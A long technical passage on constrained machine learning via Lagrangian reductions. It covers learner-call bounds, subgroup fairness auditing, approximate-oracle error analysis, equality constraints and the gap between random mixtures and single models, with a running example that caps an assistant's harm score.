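With two groups, a multiplier bound R of 10 and a gap ν of 0.05, the bound is 16 × 100 × 1.609 / 0.0025, or about 1.03 million rounds. Each round takes two learner calls, for a total of about 2 million. The resulting guarantee is weak because, even without sampling error, the mixture's error rate may be 10 percentage points above the best achievable, and the mixture may violate a limit by 11 points. Reducing both figures to about 1 point requires ν = 0.005 and R = 101, which raises the bound to about 10 billion rounds.

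Agarwal, Dudík and Wu timed single learner calls for fair regression on 1,000 examples from the law school data, using a machine with 16 GB of memory. Least squares and logistic regression took 3.5 to 3.7 seconds per call, with little difference between linear models and tree ensembles. The exact conversion to classification, which uses 40 examples per person, took 18.9 seconds. With 160 constraints, the same R and ν give a bound of about 3.3 million rounds, or 6.5 million calls. A run that long would take almost nine months at 3.5 seconds per call, and almost four years with the exact conversion. Since they ran the method at many tolerances on five data sets, their runs must have stopped far earlier.

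In the example with two groups and R = 10, the theory's bound on the excess error rate doesn't fall below 100 per cent until about 10,300 rounds, so it guarantees nothing after 50 rounds, Fairlearn's default limit. Any useful guarantee for so few rounds has to come from the gap the loop measures as it runs.

That measurement is the main reason fewer calls are needed in practice, since the bound has to cover the least favourable sequence of classifiers. The stopping test is also valid for any step size, provided that the learner is exact. In the example, the theorem prescribes a step size of 0.000625. The loan example in the previous section used 0.2, which is 320 times as large. A developer can try such a step and use the test to check whether it worked.

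The bound also assumes that a classifier may miss a constraint level by as much as 2, the largest amount possible. For the proof to work, this figure only has to hold for the classifiers that the learner returns. If every constraint stayed within 0.25 of its level throughout the run, the bound would be 64 times smaller, or about 16,000 rounds.

Finally, a good mixture needs few models, even when finding them takes many rounds. Alabi and colleagues point out that any mixture can be cut down to at most K + 1 models without changing its average losses on K groups. The same argument applies to the error rate and the two approval rates in the loan example, so four classifiers are enough there. Fairlearn searches for the best mixture after each round, which may find those classifiers sooner.

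### When there are too many constraints to list

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints m because each round multiplies the weights. The outer loop starts by spreading the total weight R evenly. To put nearly all of it on one constraint, the loop must raise that constraint's multiplier by a factor of about m + 1, which takes a number of rounds that grows with ln(m + 1).

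Suppose a developer wants parity for every group defined by a combination of values of 18 yes-or-no attributes. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such groups, with two constraints each. The bound on the number of rounds is only about eight times that for two groups, and the data needed to estimate all the groups' rates, weighted by group size, grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But the outer loop has to measure every constraint and update every multiplier in each round, and with 50 attributes there would be about 10¹⁵ groups.

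Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why a developer might want so many constraints. If a population is split evenly by race and by gender, and the two are independent, a classifier that approves only black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each gender. It satisfies parity for each attribute but rejects every black woman and every white man. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods such as reweighting and post-processing often meet the limits for single attributes while substantially violating them for intersections of attributes.

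An imperfect classifier cannot achieve parity for every conceivable subgroup, because it is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of subgroups in advance. One example is the family of all subgroups defined by a linear threshold, where a person belongs to a subgroup if a weighted sum of their protected attributes exceeds some cut-off. The family can be infinite, but it must be simple enough that the rates measured on a sample are close to those in the population.

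The limit applies to a subgroup's share of the population times the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size is necessary because nobody can estimate a tiny group's approval rate reliably, but it also weakens the protection of small groups. At a tolerance of 0.005, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population can have an approval rate 40 percentage points below the overall rate.

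### Auditing as a learning problem

Even checking a finished classifier is hard without a list of subgroups to go through. Kearns and colleagues show that this auditing problem is a learning problem. The auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone, which is easier when the classifier treats a subgroup unusually.

Suppose the classifier approves half of all people, and a subgroup with share s has an approval rate d above the average. Guessing "approved" for members of the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else is then right with probability 1/2 + 2sd. In the race and gender example, guessing "approved" only for black men is right 75 per cent of the time. If the subgroup's rate is below average, the auditor guesses the opposite. Conversely, any rule in the family that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a subgroup with unequal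 treatment. The same method works for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people whose true label is 0.

Auditing is therefore computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule in a family that beats random guessing by some margin, given that another rule in the family is known to beat it by a margin at least as large. "Agnostic" means making no assumptions about how the labels arose. Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every such problem, even for simple families such as linear thresholds or combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

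However, the equivalence holds separately for each data distribution. If logistic regression or boosting can solve the prediction problem on a given data set, it can also audit the classifier there. If the audit finds a subgroup that violates the constraint, anyone can check the violation by computing that subgroup's rate. But if it finds none, this is evidence of fairness only to the extent that the method is good at finding such subgroups.

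### Training with a second learner

Kearns and colleagues put this auditor into the outer loop. One player, the Learner, chooses classifiers, and the other, the Auditor, chooses subgroups. Each uses its own ordinary learning procedure.

The players' methods are reversed from the 2018 reduction. Here the Auditor best-responds, using one call to its learning procedure to find the subgroup whose constraint is most violated. The Learner uses a no-regret method called Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round, it adds up the costs from all previous rounds, adds random noise and calls the ordinary learner on the result. Neither player has to list the subgroups.

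If both learning procedures are exact, the algorithm comes close to the most accurate subgroup-fair mixture in a polynomial number of steps. A fair solution always exists because the family of classifiers includes one that gives everybody the same answer. But the Auditor has to respond to the whole distribution of classifiers that the noise could produce, so each step takes a lot of computation.

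Kearns and colleagues therefore used a simpler algorithm in their experiments, Fictitious Play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past choices. It needs no noise and each step is faster, but it is guaranteed only to converge eventually, not within a polynomial number of steps. They tested it on the data about crime in US communities, limiting differences in false positive rates across all subgroups defined by a linear threshold on 18 protected attributes. Both players used linear regression as their learning procedure. They report that the algorithm converged rapidly and produced classifiers that were fair to the subgroups and still useful as predictors. The experiment supports the general approach but doesn't test the polynomial guarantee, which covers a different algorithm with exact learners.

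### Objectives that are not simple averages

When there are few groups, Alabi and colleagues remove the requirement that everything be linear in the mixture. Their method minimises any function of the K group losses that changes only slightly when the losses change slightly.

One example is a delivery firm for which cutting a group's average delivery time from 2 hours to 1 matters more than cutting it from 48 hours to 47. Another is a lender that minimises its error rate plus a penalty for the difference between women's and men's shares of approved loans. The lender's objective can have local minima that are not the best solution, and a method that improves the classifier step by step could get stuck in one.

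Their algorithm, GroupOpt, avoids this by searching over possible results:

1. It lays a grid over all combinations of the K losses and sorts the grid points by the value of the objective.
2. It takes the best grid point as a target and calls the learner repeatedly. In each call, a group's weight is its average loss so far minus its target loss, so a group that is doing worse than its target gets a positive weight.
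3. If the average losses come close enough to the target, it returns the mixture of the models from these calls. Otherwise it moves on to the next grid point.

For a fixed K, the number of calls is polynomial in 1/α, where α is how far the result may be from the best possible value. The number of calls grows exponentially with K. The lender's problem has four losses, the false positive and false negative rates for each sex. At α = 0.1, the grid has 101 values per loss, or about 104 million points. With eight losses, it would have more than 10¹⁷ points. The algorithm may stop early, but in the worst case it has to try a large part of the grid.

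If the objective is convex, the algorithm doesn't need a grid. It approximates the objective by a linear function at the current losses, uses the slopes as group weights for the next learner call, and repeats. The number of calls is then also polynomial in K, so a firm choosing facility sites could treat every customer as a separate group. It could use an ordinary facility location solver to find a random choice of sites that minimises the largest expected distance for any customer.

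### What privacy adds to the cost

Fair training uses sensitive attributes such as race, and the resulting model may reveal them. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that changing one person's attribute has only a small effect on the probability of any training outcome.

Alabi analyses the effect of adding this privacy requirement when the objective and constraints are convex functions of the group losses. The number of learner calls is on the order of K⁴/α² with or without privacy, but privacy increases the amount of data needed. Each call reveals a little about the sensitive attributes, so a private learner has to add more noise per call when there are more calls, and it needs more data to offset that noise. With Alabi's general-purpose private learner, the required number of examples grows with K⁴/α³. Halving α therefore requires four times as many calls and eight times as much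 data.

An alternative is to draw the model directly from a probability distribution that favours good models, without an outer loop. The amount of data needed then grows only with K/α², but Alabi can guarantee a polynomial running time only if the losses are convex and the objective and constraint functions never decrease when a loss rises. His lower bounds on the amount of data are smaller, at K/α for the strict version of differential privacy and √K/α for a looser one. The repeated calls thus require extra data, which the number of calls doesn't reflect.

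### Lower bounds and the choice of learner

Better algorithms can't always reduce the number of calls. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study a player who repeatedly chooses among N options and tries to do almost as well as the best fixed option in hindsight. The player has an oracle that finds the best option for all past rounds in a single step. The total time needed is about √N with the oracle and N without it, and Hazan and Koren prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. When learning from a fixed sample, the time needed with such an oracle grows only with log N. For a million options, √N is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of N is about 14.

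This lower bound matters because the outer loop needs a player with low regret. It applies to options with no known structure, but the algorithms above rely on structure. Agarwal and colleagues keep an explicit list of constraints, so they can feasibly update every multiplier. Kearns and colleagues use the structure of a classifier's total cost, which is the sum of its costs on individual examples. Without such structure, an oracle for best responses isn't enough for an efficient algorithm.

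In reinforcement learning, it is less clear which learner to assume. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study environments in which an agent sees complex observations, such as camera images, but a few hidden states determine what happens next. The agent must explore, which means finding policies that reach every hidden state about as often as possible. A learner that predicts a number from a single observation is necessary for this, but earlier work gave cryptographic evidence that it isn't sufficient. Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a mild condition, a learner that predicts a number from a pair of observations is both necessary and sufficient. If the agent can also return to any observation it has already seen, the single-observation learner is enough.

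They also consider low-rank environments, a broader class in which d numerical features describe how a state and action affect what happens next. For this class, they give cryptographic evidence that the counterpart of the simpler learner is not enough, even if the agent can return to earlier observations.

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the subroutines used in algorithms for low-rank environments by how many supervised-learning calls each needs and how accurate those calls must be. The table gives the best known upper bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, A is the number of actions, and C ≥ 1 measures how well the training data cover the environment.

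| Subroutine | Supervised-learning calls | Permitted error per call |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the reward of a given policy | 1 | α²/H |
| Find the best policy in a given model of the environment | H | α²/(AC)²ᴴ |
| Find the best result over all models that fit the data | exponential in d², times H | α²/(AC)²ᴴ |

The number of calls alone can be misleading. With 10 steps, 4 actions and C = 1, finding the best policy takes only 10 calls, but each must be about 100 billion times as accurate as the call for estimating a given policy's reward. The last row describes what is often called constrained planning, although the constraint is on how well a model of the environment fits the data, not on how the agent may behave.

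Huang and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that uses a version of the least demanding subroutine. It also fits a full model of the environment's transitions, which the simple learner in Rohatgi and Foster's negative result cannot do. Each iteration takes one such fit and at most H(H − 1)/2 regressions, where H is the number of steps, or 45 regressions for 10 steps. The number of iterations is polynomial but large. For 10 steps, 4 actions, 5 features and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum reward of 10, it is about 20 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It may be possible to find the best policy with fewer calls, since lower bounds on the number of calls for these subroutines remain an open problem.

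## What happens when the learner is only approximately optimal

Agarwal and colleagues proved their guarantees for a learner that returns the exact minimiser of every objective. Few learners do, and neural network training may end far from the best solution. Cotter and colleagues assume only that the learner's answer is within ρ of the best achievable value, whatever nonnegative weights the objective and constraints carry:

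L(θₜ, λₜ) ≤ L(θ, λₜ) + ρ for every available model θ

The comparison is with the best model in the learner's own family, so ρ leaves out any loss from limited model capacity, a separate problem for language models. After T rounds, the saddle-point gap is at most

ε = ρ + R·G·√(2/T)

Here R is the multiplier bound, and G is the largest length of the vector of constraint values (g₁, …, gₘ). This vector is the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the multipliers. With one constraint, G is the largest amount by which any model can violate the limit or stay within it.

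### How the learner error enters the gap

The bound is the sum of one inequality for each player. For the multiplier player, take any fixed set of allowed multipliers λ. One update with step size η changes the squared distance to it as follows:

‖λₜ₊₁ − λ‖² ≤ ‖λₜ − λ‖² − 2η·[L(θₜ, λ) − L(θₜ, λₜ)] + η²G²

The bracket is the advantage λ would have had over the multipliers actually used. When this advantage is large, the update moves the multipliers closer to λ, which cannot happen many times because they start at most R away from it. Summing all T inequalities shows that the total advantage is at most R²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. With step size η = R/(G√(2T)), the average advantage per round is at most R·G·√(2/T).

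For the model player, averaging the learner's inequality over all rounds shows that no fixed model would have achieved an average Lagrangian more than ρ lower than the player did. Adding the two results gives the bound on the gap.

Learner errors are therefore averaged over the run instead of accumulating. If they vary between rounds, their mean can replace ρ. For example, a learner that is exact in nine rounds out of ten and misses by 0.1 in the tenth counts as ρ = 0.01. *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods* (2013) has a similar result for smooth network control problems, where the inner solver's error remains as one separate term regardless of the number of rounds.

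### From the gap to the objective and the constraints

Write f̄ and ḡᵢ for the mixture's average objective and constraint values, and λ̄ᵢ for the average multipliers. A gap of at most ε means that, for all allowed multipliers λ and all models θ,

[f̄ + Σ λᵢḡᵢ] − [f(θ) + Σ λ̄ᵢgᵢ(θ)] ≤ ε

The first section stated guarantees on the objective and the violation without proof. Each follows from a particular choice of λ and θ.

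Setting λ to zero and taking θ to be the best feasible model gives a bound on the objective. That model's constraint values are zero or negative, so the second bracket is at most f(θ), and therefore f̄ ≤ f(θ) + ε.

For the constraints, put the whole weight R on the most violated one, with violation v, and compare the mixture with itself by averaging the inequality over its models. The objective cancels, which leaves R·v − Σ λ̄ᵢḡᵢ ≤ ε. No ḡᵢ exceeds v, so the sum is at most Λ·v, where Λ is the sum of the average multipliers. If R is larger than Λ, this gives

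v ≤ ε/(R − Λ)

It remains to show that Λ is not too large, which is where the feasibility margin γ comes in. Set λ to zero again, and let θ be a model that satisfies every constraint with slack γ. Then Σ λ̄ᵢgᵢ(θ) is at most −γΛ, so

Λ ≤ (ε + f(θ) − f̄)/γ ≤ (ε + range of f)/γ

When the multipliers are high, a model that satisfies the constraints with slack has a very low Lagrangian, so a competent learner would return that model or a better one. The constraint values would then fall, and so would the multipliers.

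The model with slack can be useless in other respects. A chat assistant that refuses every request has a harm score of 0, so a developer can use that model alone to establish a slack of 0.1 under a limit of 0.1. The developer can also replace the range of f with the measured difference in helpfulness between the mixture and that model, which may be much smaller.

### A numerical example

Suppose there is one constraint, the objective has a range of 1, G = 1, the margin is 0.1, the learner error is 0.01 and the target gap is 0.02. Then Λ is at most (0.02 + 1)/0.1 = 10.2. Setting R to twice that, 20.4, limits the violation to 0.02/10.2, or about 0.002. Reducing R·G·√(2/T) to 0.01 takes 2 × (20.4/0.01)², or about 8.3 million, rounds in the worst case.

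| Learner error ρ | Margin γ | Gap ε | Λ at most | R | Violation at most | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 0.002 | 8.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0.010 | 9.9 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 | 24 | 0.017 | 115,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 | 212 | 0.001 | 9.0 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 102 | 112.2 | 0.002 | 252 million |

With a learner error of 0.1, the bound on the gap can never go below 0.1, so no number of rounds can guarantee a gap of 0.02. The bound falls to 0.2 after about 115,000 rounds, but takes about 10 million to reach 0.11, so it makes more sense to stop at 0.2.

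More rounds shrink only the term R·G·√(2/T), so the objective may stay ρ worse than the optimum no matter how many rounds are run. A larger R, however, reduces the learner error's contribution to the constraint violation. In the fourth row, R = 212 brings the violation down to 0.001 even with the poor learner. If the learner error is the same at all multipliers, it limits the quality of the model but not how closely the mixture can meet the constraints.

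The last row shows the effect of a small margin. If the developer lowers the harm limit from 0.1 to 0.01, the refusing assistant's margin shrinks to 0.01. Guaranteeing the same bound on the violation then takes 30 times as many rounds. If R stayed at 20.4, the margin argument would give no guarantee, because Λ could be as large as R. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues, which needs no margin, would still limit the violation to (1 + 0.02)/20.4, or 0.05.

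### When the error grows with the multipliers

Assuming a fixed learner error is optimistic, because many training procedures stop when further progress is small relative to the size of the objective. Suppose we rescale the weights on the objective and the constraints to sum to 1, and the learner comes within τ of the optimum. On the original scale, its error is at most τ times (1 + the sum of the multipliers). For τ = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 when the multipliers are zero and 0.11 when they sum to 10.

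The average error over the run is now τ(1 + Λ). Putting this into the margin argument, with an objective range of 1 and r for the term that shrinks with more rounds, gives

Λ ≤ (1 + τ + r)/(γ − τ)

With τ and r both 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, Λ is at most 11.3, and the guaranteed gap rises from 0.02 to 0.13. With a margin of 0.02, the gap could be 1.04, more than the whole range of the objective. If the margin is no larger than τ, the argument gives no limit on Λ. The learner may then never return the models with slack, since its error is as large as the advantage they offer.

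Cotter and colleagues reach the same condition in a second version of their method, where the weights on the objective and the constraints always sum to 1. Their lower bound on the average weight of the objective is proportional to the margin minus both players' errors, so it is useful only if the margin exceeds their sum.

### Errors in the measured constraints

The outer loop uses measured constraint values, and errors in these don't depend on how well the learner optimises. If an automatic harm scorer underestimates harm by 0.03 on average, a mixture with a measured harm score of 0.10 has a true score of 0.13. A better learner or more rounds would not reduce this error.

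Sampling error adds to the violation separately, and the analysis of Agarwal and colleagues counts it twice, because training loosens each limit by an allowance for it and the measured rate may then differ from the true rate by the same amount. For a group with 200 training examples, their formula puts the sampling error of the group's rate at up to 0.24 at 95 per cent confidence, before adding anything for the flexibility of the model family. That bound is more than 100 times the optimisation error of 0.002 in the example above.

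Sampling error can hurt the objective more than the constraints. *AL-CoLe* (2025) analyses the Lagrangian with an added squared penalty. If averages on the sample are within ζ of their true values, the constraint violation is at most ζ, but the objective can be off by (2 + the sum of the multipliers) × ζ, plus a term proportional to ζ². If the multipliers sum to 10 and ζ = 0.01, the first term is 0.12.

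Noise that averages to zero over the rounds is less harmful. If the developer measures each model on a fresh random sample, the errors partly cancel and the loop only needs more rounds. In the worst-case bounds of Cotter and colleagues, noisy gradients require about 98 times as many rounds as exact ones at 95 per cent confidence. Reusing one sample for every model loses this benefit, because the error may be similar each time.

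### A stopping test that depends on the learner

The 2018 algorithm's stopping test calls the learner to find how much the model player could still gain. If the learner's answer is ρ worse than the best one, the test understates this gain by ρ.

With ρ = 0.1 and a stopping threshold ν of 0.01, the loop may stop when the model player could still gain 0.11. The multiplier player's gain is unaffected, since computing it takes only the measured constraint values. The guarantee on the objective weakens from 0.02 to 0.12. With R = 20.4, the guarantee on the violation weakens only slightly, from 1.02/R to 1.12/R, or from 0.050 to 0.055. Fairlearn also states its guarantee in terms of a measured gap, so the same caution applies to it.

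The test exposes the problem when the learner's answer is worse than the mixture, because the measured gain is then negative, which is impossible with an exact learner. The developer can make the test stricter by running the learner from several starting points and using the best answer. But the measured gap is still only a lower bound on the true gap, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

### Multiplicative errors

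Error bounds for approximation algorithms are often multiplicative. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) uses such a bound in a closely related game. One application is a character classifier meant to minimise its loss under the worst of several kinds of image corruption. In each round, the outer loop puts more weight on the kinds with the highest losses so far, and the learner trains on the weighted combination. The learner's loss on that combination is at most α times the lowest achievable.

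Let ℓ be the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve. That model's loss is at most ℓ under every weighting, so the learner's weighted loss is at most αℓ in each round. The regret of the player who sets the weights adds the rest. With m kinds of corruption, the mixture's expected loss under each kind is at most

αℓ + √(2·ln m/T)

As before, running more rounds shrinks only the last term. With four kinds of corruption, that term falls to 0.01 after about 27,700 rounds. The constrained example needs 8.3 million, mainly because its weights can sum to 20.4 rather than 1.

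At α = 1.1, the learner's loss can exceed the best loss by up to 0.002 if the best loss is 0.02, and by up to 0.05 if it is 0.5. A multiplicative bound is therefore stronger than a fixed additive one when the best loss is close to zero. However, it makes sense only for losses with a fixed zero point. A Lagrangian has no such point, so adding a constant to the objective changes what "within 10 per cent" means. A Lagrangian can also be negative when a model meets the constraints with slack. Additive error suits constrained problems better, and Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to it.

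α is known for some problems, such as choosing a fixed number of people through whom to spread a message in a network. A greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the person who most increases the expected reach, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reach. With the outer loop, the same factor holds in the worst case across several models of how messages spread. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues have no such result and assume that standard training achieves some α.

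### Random and systematic errors

A learner cannot do better than the best model, so its error is never negative, and good rounds can't make up for bad ones. Random and systematic errors with the same mean therefore have the same effect on the bound. But random errors are easier to reduce, because the developer can train with several random seeds and keep the model with the lowest Lagrangian. This does not help if the learner makes the same mistake every time.

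One systematic error arises because gradient-based learners can't directly handle constraints on counts. Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on the adult income data with a version of equality of opportunity. The model had to identify high earners in each group at a rate of at least 95 per cent of the rate for all high earners. The learner used a smooth upper bound in place of the count.

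When the outer loop used this substitute too, the mixture far exceeded the requirement, with a test ratio of 126 per cent for black people. Its error rate was 16.3 per cent, against 14.2 per cent without constraints. When the outer loop used the true counts and only the learner used the substitute, the error rate was 14.4 per cent. The test ratios for women and black people were 94.1 and 94.9 per cent, just below the limit. Measuring the real constraint in the outer loop thus avoided most of the loss in accuracy, although the learner still optimised the substitute.

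Errors matter less if they shrink over the run. *Primal-dual ε-Subgradient Method for Distributed Optimization* (2021) finds that a constant error generally leads to a suboptimal solution, while limiting the accumulated error gives better convergence. The bound on the gap needs only the weaker condition that the mean error goes to zero. If the error in round t is 0.1/√t, the mean over 10,000 rounds is about 0.002. A developer can therefore train roughly at first and more carefully later. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning, likewise sets a separate permitted error for each round.

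### Equality constraints

Some requirements are exact, such as equal approval rates with no tolerance. A developer can write an equality as two inequalities, h(θ) ≤ 0 and −h(θ) ≤ 0, but no model satisfies both with slack. Allowing a tolerance c creates a margin of at most c. With c = 0.0001, the margin argument's bound on the sum of the multipliers would exceed 10,000.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, analyse equalities directly. Each equality gets one multiplier, which may be positive or negative. In place of slack, they require that for every direction, some model can miss the targets slightly in that direction. For equal approval rates, some classifiers must slightly favour group a and others group b. The equalities must also be independent of each other. If two groups make up the whole population, their deviations from the overall rate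 always offset each other, so one of the two equalities is redundant and must be removed.

They also prove that introducing a tolerance never increases the sum of the optimal multipliers. If the optimal multipliers for the exact equalities sum to 10, those for any tolerance sum to at most 10, so the figure of 10,000 can be far too pessimistic.

Their algorithm is the usual outer loop, but with no upper limit R on the multipliers. Let M be the number of constraints, B a bound on the size of each loss, and U the squared distance from the starting multipliers to the nearest optimal ones. (The theorem as printed omits the square, but the proof needs it.) The average Lagrangian over T rounds then differs from the best value obtainable by choosing multipliers by at most

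ρ + U/(2ηT) + ηMB²/2

With η = ρ/(MB²) and T = U/(ηρ), the bound is 2ρ, twice the learner's error. For example, with one constraint, B = 1, and a multiplier that starts at zero and has an optimal value of 10, a learner error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02 after a million rounds. A learner error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2 after 10,000 rounds.

The theorem covers only the value of the Lagrangian, not whether any of the models is feasible or close to optimal. That value can be near the optimum even when a model violates the constraint, because a better-than-optimal objective can offset the violation. The mixture's average violation is easier to determine, because every update adds η times the violation to the multiplier. For an equality constraint, the average violation is exactly the total change in the multiplier divided by ηT. If the multiplier goes from 0 to 10 over a million rounds with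 η = 0.01, the average violation is 0.001. It becomes small over many rounds with any learner, provided that the multiplier doesn't keep growing.

The experiments test a method that uses less computation by replacing each learner call with a single gradient step. On the COMPAS data, requiring exact demographic parity gave the smallest disparity between groups, about the same as allowing a tolerance of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more disparity. When Barthakur and Chamon also prescribed the approval rate, a rate of 0.5 in every group gave the same test accuracy as parity, while rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same decision.

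They then trained networks to solve a differential equation for the transport of a wave, with the equation and its boundary conditions as constraints. In the easier case, the average error was 0.6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for fixed penalty weights. In the harder case, it was 31 per cent, compared with 56 per cent, but the five runs varied too much for a firm conclusion.

One image classification experiment required the training loss of every class to be zero. The constraints did not improve accuracy. With ten classes, it was 95.0 per cent with or without them, and with 100 classes it was 75.2 per cent with them and 76.1 per cent without. But the final multipliers for the 100 classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the classes' test errors, so they could be used to identify the hard classes without any extra data.

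### What a developer can check when the learner error is unknown

Nobody knows ρ for neural networks. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019), which gives a reduction for another definition of fairness, says its assumed learner is "in practice, implemented with a heuristic". *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2018) distinguishes heuristics that sometimes return nothing but are never wrong from heuristics with no guarantee of correctness. Neural network training is of the second kind, for which there may be no efficient way to tell whether the answer is within a given error.

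The developer can still measure the mixture's constraint values on new data equally well whether the learner is good or bad. The developer can also compute the multiplier player's regret from the recorded multipliers and constraint values, but does not know how much better another feasible model could be.

Comparing the models from a run can reveal some of the learner's error, because the learner could have returned any of them in any round. Suppose that at λ = 3 it returned a model with f = −0.60 and g = 0.02, which gives a Lagrangian of −0.54. If another round produced a model with f = −0.58 and g = −0.02, that model's Lagrangian at λ = 3 is −0.64, so the learner missed the optimum by at least 0.10. This check needs no further training, but passing it is only weak evidence that the learner's error is small, because the learner may have missed the same better model in every round.

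A persistent violation can mean that no model meets the limit, that R is too small, or that the learner fails to find models that meet it. If the developer has a model that meets the limit, such as the refusing assistant, the learner error must be at least R·v minus the difference in objective between that model and the mixture, minus the multiplier player's regret. With R = 20.4, a violation of 0.1, a difference of at most 1 and a regret of 0.01, the learner error is at least 1.03. In that case the developer should improve the learner before relaxing the limit.

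## From a random mixture of models to a single model

The guarantees so far all concern a mixture of models. Their proofs average over the rounds of the outer loop, so they don't bound the constraint values of any individual model. If the objective and constraints are convex in the parameters, the developer can average the parameters of all T models. This single model does at least as well as the mixture on the objective and on every constraint. For neural networks, the objective and constraints aren't convex in the parameters, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

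### A one-dimensional example

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single parameter x. With a limit of 0.6, their example is:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, for 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2

As x rises, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best feasible choice is the point where the sine is exactly 0.6.

| Choice | cos x (lower is better) | sin x (limit 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
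| x = 0.644 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x = π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture: π/2 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.4 on average | 0.6 on average |

No penalty coefficient c makes x = 0.644 the minimiser. The penalised objective cos x + c·sin x is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The objective equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any c below 1 therefore gives π/2, which violates the limit, and any c above 1 gives 0, which satisfies it with far more slack than necessary. At c = 0.75 the penalised objective has zero slope at 0.644, but that point is its maximum.

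The outer loop doesn't find the point either. With an exact learner and step size η, the multiplier rises by 0.4η whenever the learner returns π/2 and falls by 0.6η whenever it returns 0. The multiplier eventually stays near 1, and the learner returns π/2 three times for every two times it returns 0. This produces the mixture in the last row, which scores 0.4, while the best single point scores 0.8. The duality gap is the difference, 0.4.

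The mixture meets the limit on average, but 60 per cent of the time it draws a model that breaks it. Its better score depends entirely on those draws, because a mixture can beat the best single model that meets the limits only by including models that violate one. If every model in a mixture met the limits, the best of them would score at least as well as their average, and the developer could use that model alone.

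This is acceptable for some constraints. An approval rate describes many decisions together, and if a model is drawn separately for each applicant, the actual share of approvals will be close to the average. A safety limit, however, often has to hold for the system that a particular user gets. In the running example, the first two learner calls returned assistants with harm scores of 0.3 and 0.06. A mixture that uses the first with probability 1/6 has an average score of exactly 0.1 and meets the limit, but one conversation in six is with an assistant whose harm score is three times the limit. A user who wants that assistant can keep starting new conversations and has an 84 per cent chance of getting it within ten attempts. If the developer draws only once, before deployment, there is a one-in-six chance that every user gets it.

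Mixtures also take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and can make a decision feel less fair because it is random, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) note in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*.

Ramirez and colleagues recovered the best single point at all eight limits they tested between 0.1 and 0.8. They made the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, because plain gradient updates of x and the multiplier don't converge on this problem. This is equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. With the multiplier at 0.75, the penalty (k/2)(sin x − 0.6)² makes x = 0.644 a local minimum once k exceeds about 2, and the lowest point on the interval once k exceeds 6.25. However, the method is no longer a plain reduction. When the constraint limits an average over a data set, the squared penalty is not a sum over examples,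 so a learner that accepts only example weights can't minimise it directly.

### A mixture of m + 1 models

In the cosine problem, one of the two endpoints meets the limit, but in an example from Cotter and colleagues, every model that an exact learner can return is infeasible. The developer chooses a point in a rectangle to minimise a strictly concave objective, and three linear constraints confine the feasible points to a triangle inside the rectangle. The Lagrangian is strictly concave for any multipliers, so its minimum is always at one of the rectangle's four corners, all of which lie outside the triangle. Whichever corner the model player picks, the multiplier player gains by putting more weight on a violated constraint. Training therefore can't converge to a pure equilibrium (a saddle point with a single model), because none exists.

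A mixture still satisfies all three constraints on average if the weighted average of the corners lies in the triangle, but every model drawn from the mixture violates at least one constraint.

Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of m + 1 models is enough to preserve the objective and m constraints. The argument of Alabi and colleagues in the section on learner calls, which preserves K averages with K + 1 models, would take m + 2. Each model's m constraint values form a point in m-dimensional space, and the mixture's constraint values are a weighted average of these points. By Carathéodory's theorem, m + 1 or fewer of these points can be reweighted to give the same average. At an exact saddle point, every model in the mixture minimises the Lagrangian at the average multipliers, because the model player would otherwise gain by dropping it. All the models therefore have the same Lagrangian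 value, so matching the constraint values also matches the objective.

To find such a mixture, the developer measures the objective and constraints for each stored model and solves a small linear programme for the probabilities p₁, …, p_T:

minimise Σ pₜ f(θₜ) subject to Σ pₜ gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ v for every i, with pₜ ≥ 0 and Σ pₜ = 1

Here v is the permitted violation. Cotter and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the smallest v ≥ 0 for which the programme has a solution. A solution at a corner of the feasible region satisfies at least T of the programme's conditions with equality. One of these is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are constraints, so at least T − m − 1 of the probabilities must be zero.

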